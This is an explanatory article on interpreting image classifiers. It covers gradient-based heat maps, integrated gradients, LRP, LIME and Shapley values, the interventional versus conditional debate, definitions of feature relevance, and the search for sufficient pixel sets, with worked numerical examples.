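# Why interpreting deep networks is hard when inputs carry much irrelevant information

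## How classifiers read images and how heat maps try to explain them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, and the people who build or rely on them often want to know which parts of a picture led to a particular answer, such as the dog or the grass behind it. Interpretability research tries to find this out, and its best-known product is the heat map, a version of the picture in which colour shows how much each spot contributed to the answer. Reading a heat map correctly is harder than it looks, largely because a picture contains so much that has nothing to do with its category.

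### Pixels, scores and labels

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers. A colour picture has three per pixel, for red, green and blue, each usually a whole number from 0 to 255. A classifier is a function that turns this list into a much shorter one, with one score for each class. If $x$ is the picture, $S_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$, and the class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

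A deep network builds this function out of layers of small units called neurons. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes each neuron as taking a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and passing the result through a simple nonlinear step. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

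Training sets the weights. An algorithm repeatedly runs labelled pictures through the network, compares the scores with the labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper, fitted 60 million weights in this way to 1.2 million pictures from 1,000 classes. For 17.0% of new pictures, the right class was not among the network's five highest scores. Each training label applies to a whole picture and doesn't mark which part justifies it, so any regularity that helps predict the label can end up in the weights.

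### How much more an image holds than its label

Image classifiers commonly take inputs of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, an image contains 150,528 numbers, or about 1.2 million bits at 8 bits each. Identifying one of 1,000 classes takes at most log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10, so the raw image has about 120,000 times as many bits as its label.

That ratio overstates the real surplus because neighbouring pixels are redundant. A pixel of clear blue sky nearly always has another beside it, which adds little information. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) finds that natural images have a surprisingly low intrinsic dimension, which is the number of variables needed to describe a collection of data. In the paper's experiments, classifiers needed more examples to learn when the intrinsic dimension was higher, while the pixel count had little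 effect on how well they generalised. But even if some ideal compression shrank a picture a hundredfold, about 12,000 bits would remain against the label's 10, and they would describe the lighting, the pose, the camera angle, the furniture and so on.

A label that carries little information can still depend on every pixel. Suppose a black-and-white image is labeled "odd" or "even" according to its number of white pixels. The label carries a single bit, yet flipping any pixel changes it. The bit count measures how much information about the picture the label leaves out, but not where in the picture the bits it keeps come from. Researchers use attribution to investigate this.

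### From gradients to scores for pixels

An attribution scores each part of an input for its share in a model's output. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) describes this as assigning credit or blame to the input features. A heat map is an attribution drawn as an image, with one score per pixel or patch.

The simplest attribution is the gradient: the rate at which a class score changes when one pixel value changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the linear case. If a score is just a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight shows how strongly its pixel can move the score. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given picture $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

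$$S_c(x) \approx w \cdot x + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\Big|_{x_0}$$

Their map shows the magnitude of $w$ at each pixel, taking the largest of the three colour values. Computing it takes only one backward pass through the network.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the high-scoring pixels to lie on the object, and they tested this by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in a public contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, which is respectable for a network trained on labels alone. The winning entry, which had object positions to learn from, had an error rate of 29.9%. But the contest measured whether a map falls on the object, not whether the network's score depended on those pixels.

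A gradient also measures change. In a network that detects cars, it shows what would make a picture more or less of a car, but Montavon and colleagues point out that the more basic question is what makes it a car in the first place. Gradient times input is a quick attempt to answer that question. It multiplies each gradient value by the pixel value, giving $w_i x_i$. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how setting that input to zero would affect the output. A pixel gets a large score only if its value is sizeable and the output is sensitive to it.

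A model that takes three grey pixels as input is enough to show how the two methods differ. Each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the model's score is $S(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3$. For the picture (0.9, 0.4, 0), the score is 1.8 − 0.4 + 0 = 1.4.

| Pixel | Value | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Pixel 3 is the most important of the three by the gradient, but it has no importance by gradient times input. Both are correct, because brightening pixel 3 would raise the score faster than brightening either of the others, and pixel 3 is black in this picture, so it contributes nothing to the 1.4. The gradient column would be the same for every picture, since in a linear model it lists the weights.

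### Compared with what?

Saying that a black pixel contributes nothing assumes that a black pixel is an absent one. The value that stands in for an absent part is called the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace the idea to the way people ordinarily assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For object recognition they propose an all-black image. Shrikumar and colleagues call the baseline a "reference input", and their method, DeepLIFT, scores each neuron by how far its activity differs from its activity on that reference. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common choices, including the average of the data, samples from the training set and a blurred copy of the image.

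If we replace the black baseline in the three-pixel model with a mid-grey of 0.5, each contribution becomes $w_i(x_i - 0.5)$, which gives 0.8, 0.1 and −1.5. The total is −0.6, the difference between this picture's score of 1.4 and the 2.0 that a uniformly mid-grey picture would get. Pixel 3 goes from irrelevant to strong evidence against the class, and pixel 2's contribution changes sign, though the model and the picture are the same as before.

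### Methods for networks that are not linear

In a real network, the gradient can be zero for an input that affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$, the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, even though moving the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

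Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the picture $x$:

$$z(t) = (1 - t)\,x' + t\,x, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\big(z(t)\big)\,dt$$

Here $z(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the picture, and $\partial_i f$ is the gradient for input $i$. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, as it should be. In general, the scores sum to the difference between the output for the picture and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. The 2017 paper also argued that integrated gradients are unique in satisfying certain natural requirements, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients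 Attribution Method* that later work produced counterexamples. They establish uniqueness under other sets of requirements within a restricted class of methods.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output score as the total "relevance" and divide it among the neurons of the layer below, then the layer below that, until it reaches the pixels. In the basic rule, neuron $i$ receives from neuron $k$ a share proportional to what it fed into $k$ on the way up:

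$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores sum to the output. Positive scores indicate evidence for the class, and negative scores indicate evidence against it.

Bach and colleagues warn that a correct total guarantees little, because many ways of dividing the score satisfy the same conservation law. One of their examples divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. Applied to the three-pixel picture with its black baseline, that rule would give about 1.15, 0.25 and 0. The sum is still 1.4, but pixel 2, which lowers the score, appears as evidence for the class. The basic LRP rule has a different limitation. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that it reduces to gradient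 times input when the network's nonlinear steps are piecewise linear, as the ReLU is, and the calculation includes the constant terms.

LIME explains a network's classifications using only its inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the picture into superpixels (patches of adjoining, similar pixels), grey out random selections of them and record the classifier's output each time. They then fit a linear model that predicts the output from which patches were visible, giving more weight to samples close to the original picture. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. The procedure remains in use; *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) applies it to classifiers of document images and examines how the choice of patches affects it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no list of present and absent patches can explain a model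 that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tone covers the whole picture.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Add the parts of a picture one at a time in random order, note how much the output changes when part $i$ arrives, and average over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

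$F$ is the set of all parts, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the parts in $S$ are present. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that, among explanations that add up one effect per part, only this one meets three conditions: the effects sum to the output, missing parts have zero effect, and a part's effect never falls when the model changes so that the part contributes more. Calculating the effects exactly requires the output for every subset of parts. Three pixels have 8 subsets, but a 224 by 224 picture cut into 196 square patches has about 10⁵⁹, so in practice people estimate the effects from a sample of subsets.

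### Why the methods disagree

On the three-pixel model with a black baseline, integrated gradients, LRP's basic rule and Shapley values all return 1.8, −0.4 and 0, the same scores as gradient times input. LIME does too if every pixel is its own patch and black replaces grey. The methods give different answers once a model combines its inputs nonlinearly. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers. Both inputs are 0 in the baseline, and they are 1 and 3 in the case to explain, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credit the whole rise to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to that case. Shapley values credit half to each input, because neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective",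 and it is hard to see what further fact about the function could decide it.

Attribution methods disagree widely on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods across four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a heat map can be interpreted only alongside the assumptions behind it.

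In his textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, Christoph Molnar ran a standard network on a photograph of a dog sitting behind a book, which the network labelled "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient highlighted the dog and some areas around the book. Grad-CAM, a coarser method that takes its gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, highlighted only the book. For a bowl of ramen, which the network correctly labelled "soup bowl", a smoothed version of the gradient highlighted the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the eggs and the upper part of the bowl.

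The heat map that highlights the book may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the network used the book, in which case the network is at fault. Molnar points out that there is no ground truth to check the map against. The viewer adds to the problem because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, a heat map is only a mask over a picture, and the person looking at it supplies the explanation "the model chose this class because of that part", usually without noticing.

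Which parts of the greyhound picture matter to the decision, and what does "matter" mean here? What does this dog have in common with the other greyhounds in the training set, when the photographs differ in almost every pixel? Can a heat map answer either question, given that it scores the pixels of one picture at a time?

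## What it means for part of an input to matter

Part of a picture can matter in two senses. It is informative if knowing it alone changes the probability of the class, and a particular classifier uses it if changing it can change the output. Informativeness is a property of the data and use is a property of the trained model, so either can hold without the other.

### Four cases

Take a classifier that separates dogs from cats.

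| | The model uses it | The model doesn't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | The muzzle | The tail, if the network goes by the muzzle alone |
| Not informative | The lighting on the wall behind the animal | Random clutter in the background |

Dogs and cats have different muzzles, and a good network responds to that difference. Their tails differ too, but once a network can separate the training pictures by muzzle, training has almost no error left to reduce, so the weights may never come to depend on the tail. If they don't, painting out the tail doesn't change the network's score.

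If people photograph dogs and cats equally often in dim rooms, the brightness of the wall behind the animal doesn't by itself help a network tell which animal it is. But it does indicate how much of the darkness in the fur comes from the room, so a network that corrects for this will change its score when the wall changes. Statisticians call such a part of the input a suppressor, and *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) gives background lighting as an example.

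A heat map gives only one number for each part of the input, so it can't answer both questions. Even if the map described the network perfectly, a viewer may wrongly conclude from a highlighted wall that cats live in brighter rooms, or from a blank tail that dogs and cats have similar tails.

Causal relevance is another separate notion. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as having no causal relevance if intervening to set it to any value leaves the distribution of the response unchanged. If the response is the model's output, a feature is causally relevant when the model uses it. But no pixel is causally relevant to which animal stood in front of the camera, because editing a photograph doesn't change the animal.

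### Parts that are informative only together

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, each −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let the label be their product, $y = x_1 x_2$. If $x_1$ is +1, then $y$ equals $x_2$, which is +1 half the time. If $x_1$ is −1, then $y$ equals $-x_2$, which is also +1 half the time. Knowing $x_1$ alone therefore gives no information about $y$, and the same is true of $x_2$, but knowing both determines $y$ completely. This function is exclusive or (XOR), since $y$ is −1 exactly when the two inputs differ.

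Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, measure what a feature $X_j$ adds when the features in a set $S$ are already known:

$$I_S(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, S] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S]$$

$x_1$ adds 0 − 0 = 0 when nothing else is known, but once $x_2$ is known it adds $x_1 x_2 - 0$, which is −1 or +1 and so as large as the label itself. Martin and Haufe conclude that scoring features one at a time is not enough. Their conclusion is right, but their printed example fails because it uses the values 0 and 1. With those values, learning that one variable is 1 raises the chance that the product is 1 from a quarter to a half.

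Labelling a black-and-white image by whether it has an odd or even number of white pixels applies the same function to more inputs. If every pixel is an independent coin toss, a person who knows all but one of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image still has only a 50% chance of guessing the label. Photographs contain many milder versions of this. A dark or light pixel alone gives little information about the class, but side by side they form an edge.

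### Strong and weak relevance

Photographs also contain a great deal of repetition, which makes trouble of another kind: a part can carry evidence and still be dispensable, because other parts carry the same evidence. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, proposed two degrees of relevance to deal with this. A feature $X_i$ is strongly relevant if, for some values that can occur,

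$$P(Y \mid X_i, S_i) \neq P(Y \mid S_i)$$

where $S_i$ is the set of all the other features. Removing such a feature loses something that nothing else supplies. A feature is weakly relevant if it isn't strongly relevant but the inequality holds for some smaller set of other features. Anything else is irrelevant.

Their test case has five binary features. $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are independent coin tosses, $X_4$ is always the opposite of $X_2$, $X_5$ is always the opposite of $X_3$, and the label is $X_1$ XOR $X_2$. Intuitively, $X_1$ is indispensable, one of $X_2$ and $X_4$ is needed but either will do, and $X_3$ and $X_5$ are useless. None of the four definitions that John and colleagues examined gives that answer:

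| A feature is relevant if it ... | Features that qualify |
|---|---|
| appears in every Boolean formula for the label | $X_1$ |
| changes the probability of the label by itself | None |
| changes the joint probability of the label and the other features | All five |
| changes the probability of the label when all the others are known | $X_1$ |

The last row is strong relevance, and adding weak relevance includes $X_2$ and $X_4$ but still excludes $X_3$ and $X_5$. Inputs that are exact opposites of each other are rare in practice, but John and colleagues point out that ordinary encodings have the same effect. If four yes-or-no inputs represent a colour, any one of them follows from the other three, and most definitions then count all four as irrelevant. Pixels are nearly as redundant. The neighbours of a pixel in the middle of a muzzle predict its value almost perfectly, so hardly any single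 pixel is strongly relevant to more than a tiny degree, even where the muzzle as a whole is decisive.

Even so, some statisticians want importance to reflect strong relevance. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) propose as a minimal axiom that a feature should get zero importance if and only if it adds nothing about the outcome once all the others are known. They assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, which excludes cases like the five binary features. They also accept that the size of the score depends on its purpose. The number of rooms in a house and its floor area overlap as predictors of price, so someone interested in unique contributions would give both lower scores, while someone who only wants good predictors would not.

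Under the axiom, the wall in the dog and cat pictures is important, because its brightness gives information about the animal once the fur pixels are known. A measure that scores each part alone gives the wall zero, but it also gives zero to both factors of the product. Crediting the factors but not the wall requires a further reason to treat them differently, and the probabilities of the label don't obviously provide one.

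A feature's relevance in the data also doesn't determine whether a model will use it. John and colleagues built a data set whose label depends on four binary features, then added a random feature and one that agrees with the label 75% of the time. ID3, an algorithm that grows a decision tree by choosing one feature at a time, put the 75% feature at the top of the tree and split on the random one further down. C4.5, a later algorithm of the same kind, also put the 75% feature at the top, and its error rate was 18.8%. The error fell to zero with a search that removed features whenever doing so helped. The random feature in ID3's tree is used but uninformative, which puts it in the same cell of the table as the wall, but here the model gains nothing from using it.

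### True to the model or true to the data

The distinction between informative and used parts is behind a long dispute about Shapley values. Calculating them requires the output $v(S)$ for every subset $S$ of the parts, but a model can't run on half an input, and something has to fill the gaps. There are two main proposals:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

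We compute the interventional value by keeping the known parts $x_S$ fixed and drawing the missing parts $X_{\bar S}$ from the data regardless of $x_S$. We compute the conditional value, which some papers call observational, by drawing the missing parts only from cases that agree with $x_S$.

Two features are enough to show the difference. Suppose both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.6, and the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which doesn't use the second feature. The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1, while the average output is 0. Given $x_2 = 1$, the expected value of $x_1$ is 0.6.

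| Filling rule | Order of arrival | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1, then 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Interventional | 2, then 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1, then 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 2, then 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Averaging over the two orders gives interventional Shapley values of 1 and 0 and conditional values of 0.7 and 0.3. The unused feature's conditional value is 0.3 because learning it first raises the expected output from 0 to 0.6, while learning it second changes nothing. As the correlation approaches 1, both conditional values approach 0.5.

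Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same pattern in health records. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no credit, while conditional values gave it some and gave the other four features less. Chen and colleagues consider this useful because conditional values can reveal when a model without access to a sensitive attribute still depends on it through correlated inputs.

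The argument for interventional values is that an explanation of a model should describe the model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that only interventional values are guaranteed to be zero for a feature that never changes the prediction. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue on causal grounds that dropping a feature calls for unconditional expectations. The theory behind the software package SHAP called for conditional expectations, which the software approximated with unconditional ones. They think the software was right to use these and that later attempts to "improve" it were mistaken. They distinguish the world from the input vector. A patient's weight may affect their heart rate, but typing a new weight into a program doesn't change the heart rate entered in the next field.

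In an experiment on loans, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them, in order, to the average. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional value of a feature is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, its weight times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how much the score changes when the feature is reset to the mean. The experiment illustrates what interventional values are for, but it gives little independent evidence that they are better.

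The main objection to interventional values is that they evaluate the model on inputs that could never occur. For images, an interventional fill might combine a greyhound's head with patches from a random other photograph, and training did not determine how the network should respond to such an image. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland defended conditional values for risk management on these grounds, since strongly correlated features can otherwise receive implausibly large scores. A dishonest developer can also exploit the model's behaviour on impossible inputs to hide a bias from the explanation.

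Conditional values can also make sense when the model is only a means of studying something else. Chen and colleagues took gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to exactly zero and tends to keep one gene from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the true 40, because it gave credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped but that were correlated with genes it had kept. But interventional values worked about as well when they fitted an elastic net instead, which spreads weight across correlated genes. This approach took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

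Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, illustrate the disagreement with one formula in two settings. The model is again $f = X_1$, with a correlated $X_2$. In a court, $X_1$ is a previous offence and $X_2$ is race, and a convict who asks whether the program used race should get an answer of zero. In a hospital, $X_1$ is a high heart rate and $X_2$ is obesity, and a patient would want to know that losing weight could lower the predicted risk. That advice works only if obesity raises the heart rate, which a correlation alone doesn't show. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that causal values would be more intuitive, but use conditional ones because people seldom know the causal structure.

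One remedy is to split each conditional value into a direct part and a part that arises through dependence on other features. In the two-feature calculation, feature 1's 0.7 is entirely direct, and feature 2's 0.3 comes entirely from dependence. This split seems more useful than either set of values alone because it shows that feature 2 receives credit even though the model never uses it. But the direct parts don't add up to the output, so they can't replace the interventional values.

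Researchers have not settled on one answer. In their 2026 taxonomy of additive attribution, Sarpong and Commey treat the two as answers to different questions. The interventional version measures how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline, while the conditional version measures how the expected prediction changes when someone observes the feature. The two agree only when the features are independent, so Sarpong and Commey want every study to name the version it computes. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used implementation for tree-based models, default to the interventional version. The conditional version requires an estimate of how the missing features are distributed given every possible set of known ones, which is very hard for a photograph divided into 196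 patches.

"True to the data" is a slightly misleading name for conditional values, because they explain the model's output, not the label. Suppose the calculation included a third feature that predicts the label well but is independent of the other two and unused by the model. This feature would be informative, but its conditional value would be zero, like its interventional value, because observing it doesn't help predict the model's output. Interventional values come close to measuring whether a model uses a part of the input, but neither kind measures whether that part is informative.

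### Relevant to which question

Every attribution also depends on which output we choose to explain. In the photograph of a greyhound behind a book, the book is a distraction when we explain why the network answered "greyhound", but it is the main evidence when we explain why a book class also got a high score.

People's judgements about photographs depend on the question in the same way. *SADL* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of objects that draw attention away from a photograph's intended subject. These distractors are things a person might want to edit out, and their definition does not use a classifier's score. An object counts as a distractor if it stands out visually, lies close to the subject, looks out of place, belongs to the same category as the subject or is large beside it. Even then, it does not count if the subject is wearing or holding it, if it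 is ordinary background, or if what the subject is doing would make no sense without it.

The benchmark has 1,000 photographs and 1,800 cases, because many photographs appear more than once, each time with a different named subject. A picture of a woman walking a dog yields one case about the woman and another about the dog. In 59.8% of pairs of cases that share a photograph, at least one object is a distractor for one subject but not for the other, even though the pixels are identical.

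The share of objects that switch may be much lower than that figure, because each case has about eight candidate objects and a pair counts if even one of them switches. Several of the criteria mention the subject, which makes some switching inevitable. The labels are also partly subjective. The two main annotators agreed on 77% of objects, a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.534. They agreed much more on nearness, category and size than on whether something stands out or looks out of place.

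Nguyen and colleagues also tested models that take both images and text, and found that the stronger ones applied the exceptions too freely. GPT-4.1 identified 65.1% of the distractors under the full rules and 88.9% when the instructions left out the exceptions. The task was to judge whether an object belonged with the named subject, but the researchers think the models were judging whether it suited the scene.

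### Why an outline of the object is not a ground truth

A network may have learned to rely on something other than the object, so the obvious way to check a heat map can mislead. That check is to outline the object and see whether the highlighted pixels fall inside, much as Simonyan and colleagues' contest did with boxes.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that looks for tumours in X-rays. If every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom, the network will learn to use the cross as a shortcut. A heat map that highlights the cross correctly shows what the network relies on, but a doctor would consider it a bad map, and it would score poorly when compared with an outline of the tumour. The same problem is harder to see in ordinary photographs. If a bird species nearly always appears among trees,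 nobody knows in advance how much a network relies on the trees, so an outline of the bird can't serve as the right answer.

One alternative that doesn't require a right answer is to hide parts of the picture and measure how the network's output changes. A popular measure, Average Drop, is how far the class probability falls when everything the map doesn't highlight is suppressed. A map that highlights every pixel gets a perfect score because nothing is suppressed.

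Another approach is to build pictures for which the right answer is known. Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They varied the colour, size, rotation and position of the shapes at random. All six classes share the same set of backgrounds, so the background gives no information about the class. The networks still reached about 99% accuracy on test pictures whose backgrounds they had never seen in training. Domeniconi and colleagues take the pixels of the shape as the ground truth and treat any score on the background as an error. Of all the evaluation measures they compared, Average Drop had the weakest correlation with the ground-truth scores, both here and on a second synthetic data set.

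The design improves on outlines in photographs because it rules out the trees and the cross. But it controls whether the background is informative, not whether the network uses it, and a heat map is supposed to show what the network uses. A network could reach 99% accuracy while using nearby background to judge the contrast of a shape, just as the dog and cat classifier used the wall. It could also identify triangles by their corners alone, and then a correct map would leave most of the shape blank. Empty shapes are also a problem, because the only difference between an empty circle and a filled one of the same size and colour is that the background shows through the middle. A network that tells them apart must use the pixels there, whether or not anyone counts them as part of the circle. Replacing the background around a fixed shape and measuring how much the score changes would directly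 test whether the network uses the background.

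## Finding the parts that are enough for a decision

We can check a heat map by replacing part of the picture and watching the network's score. We can also use this method for a different kind of explanation, in which we look for a set of pixels that is enough on its own for the network to give the same answer, instead of scoring every pixel.

### Sufficient and necessary parts

A set of parts $S$ is sufficient if the decision stays the same as long as those parts keep their values:

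$$f(x_S, z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every choice of } z$$

Here $x_S$ is the picture's values on $S$, and $z_{\bar S}$ is any replacement values for the parts outside $S$. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) pairs sufficient sets with contrastive sets. A set is contrastive if changing the values of its parts can change the decision while the rest of the picture stays fixed. A set is sufficient exactly when the parts outside it do not form a contrastive set. A part is necessary if changing it alone can change the decision, and such a part belongs to every sufficient set.

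Suppose a photograph shows two greyhounds. One network's greyhound score is 1 if at least one of them is visible and 0 otherwise, while a second network's score is 1 only if both are visible.

| | Either dog is enough | Both dogs are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient sets | {left}, {right} | {left, right} |
| Necessary parts | None | Left and right |
| Score after removing one dog | 1 | 0 |
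| Shapley value of each dog | ½ | ½ |

If either dog is enough for the decision, removing one at a time makes both look unimportant. Shapley values give each dog one half, because whichever is added first raises the score from 0 to 1. But each dog also gets one half when the network needs both, so we can't tell from the Shapley values which kind of network we have.

Redundant evidence also means that no single part explains the answer. {left} is as good as {right}, and a method that returns only one may have picked it because of the order in which it tried them. Photographs of a single dog have the same problem on a smaller scale if the muzzle, ears and legs can each identify it.

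The definition is too strict for most photographs, since painting a large cat over everything outside $S$ could change the prediction. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) therefore lets the other pixels change only slightly. Other methods fill them with random values or a single baseline. These choices can produce different sufficient sets.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

The obvious search starts with the whole picture and drops one part at a time, putting it back if the decision can change without it. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* does this with a verifier, a program that proves whether any allowed change to the dropped pixels can alter the network's answer. The search ends at a minimal set, meaning no other part can be dropped, but this isn't always the smallest possible set. If a network needs either patch A or patches B and C together, dropping A first leaves {B, C}, while dropping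 B first leaves A alone.

In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) analysed the search in the case where pixels are black or white and the classifier outputs 0 or 1. They set each pixel outside $S$ to black or white with equal probability, and accept $S$ if the output stays the same with at least a chosen probability. Adding a pixel to $S$ can lower the probability that the output stays the same. For example, suppose a two-pixel classifier outputs 1 on every input except (1, 0), and the picture is (1, 1). If neither pixel is fixed, the output is 1 with 75% probability. Fixing only the first pixel lowers this to 50%, and fixing both raises it to 100%.

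Deciding whether some set of at most $k$ pixels passes is complete for NP<sup>PP</sup>, a class that contains search problems where even checking a proposed solution can require counting over exponentially many cases. Finding a set close to the smallest is also hard. The set of all $d$ pixels always passes, and it is at most $d$ times the size of the smallest. Macdonald and colleagues proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$, for any $\alpha > 0$, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

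Their proof builds a logic puzzle into the classifier, which answers 1 if its inputs solve the puzzle or if a long list of extra inputs are all 1. If the puzzle has a solution, fixing the few inputs that the solution needs is enough; otherwise, nearly the whole list must be fixed. Even a rough estimate of the smallest set's size would therefore reveal whether the puzzle can be solved. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) shows that when the replacement values come from a finite data set, no fast algorithm can find even one minimal set for every neural network, again unless P = NP.

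These are worst-case results, and a network trained on photographs may be much easier to analyse than one built to encode a difficult puzzle. But they explain why practical methods use approximations.

### Masks that preserve the score

Macdonald and colleagues make the problem manageable by giving each pixel a weight $s_i$ between 0 and 1 instead of keeping or dropping it outright:

$$\min_{s \in [0,1]^d}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Phi(x) - \Phi(y)\big)^2\Big] + \lambda \sum_i s_i, \qquad y_i = s_i x_i + (1 - s_i)\, n_i$$

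$\Phi$ is the classifier's score and $y$ blends the picture with random noise $n$. The first term, the distortion, measures how much the score changes, and the second penalises keeping many pixels. The names "rate" and "distortion" come from lossy compression, where shortening a signal's description makes it less accurate. The weights vary continuously, so gradient descent can adjust them.

To compare their method with others, they started from pure noise, restored the pixels in order from highest score to lowest, and recorded how quickly the distortion fell. On handwritten digits, it fell fastest with their method, which highlighted an area at the top of a 6 that distinguishes it from a 0 or an 8. On colour photographs, their method did best only while few pixels were visible. The test somewhat favours their method because it measures the same distortion that the method minimises.

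*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski et al., 2026) introduces SEAMS, a method of the same family that replaces the noise with material from the picture itself. Unselected pixels take their values from a mixture of two copies of the picture, one heavily blurred and the other warped, flipped and recoloured. The optimisation adjusts the mask and its total budget to keep the network's output on this composite close to the original output.

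The researchers then kept only the 10% of pixels that each method ranked highest and replaced the rest with estimates from the surrounding pixels, plus noise. They tested two vision transformers, which are networks that process a picture as a sequence of patches. With SEAMS, the average probability of the class was 74.2% for one and 76.3% for the other. The next best method, DAVE, reached 56.4% and 58.9%. SEAMS took about 49 seconds per picture in this setting. Cutting the optimisation from 500 steps to 50 raised the result on the same kind of test from 73.1% to 79.6%, because a longer run produces a sparser mask and leaves fewer pixels ranked. The score therefore partly reflects how well a mask suits the fixed 10% cutoff.

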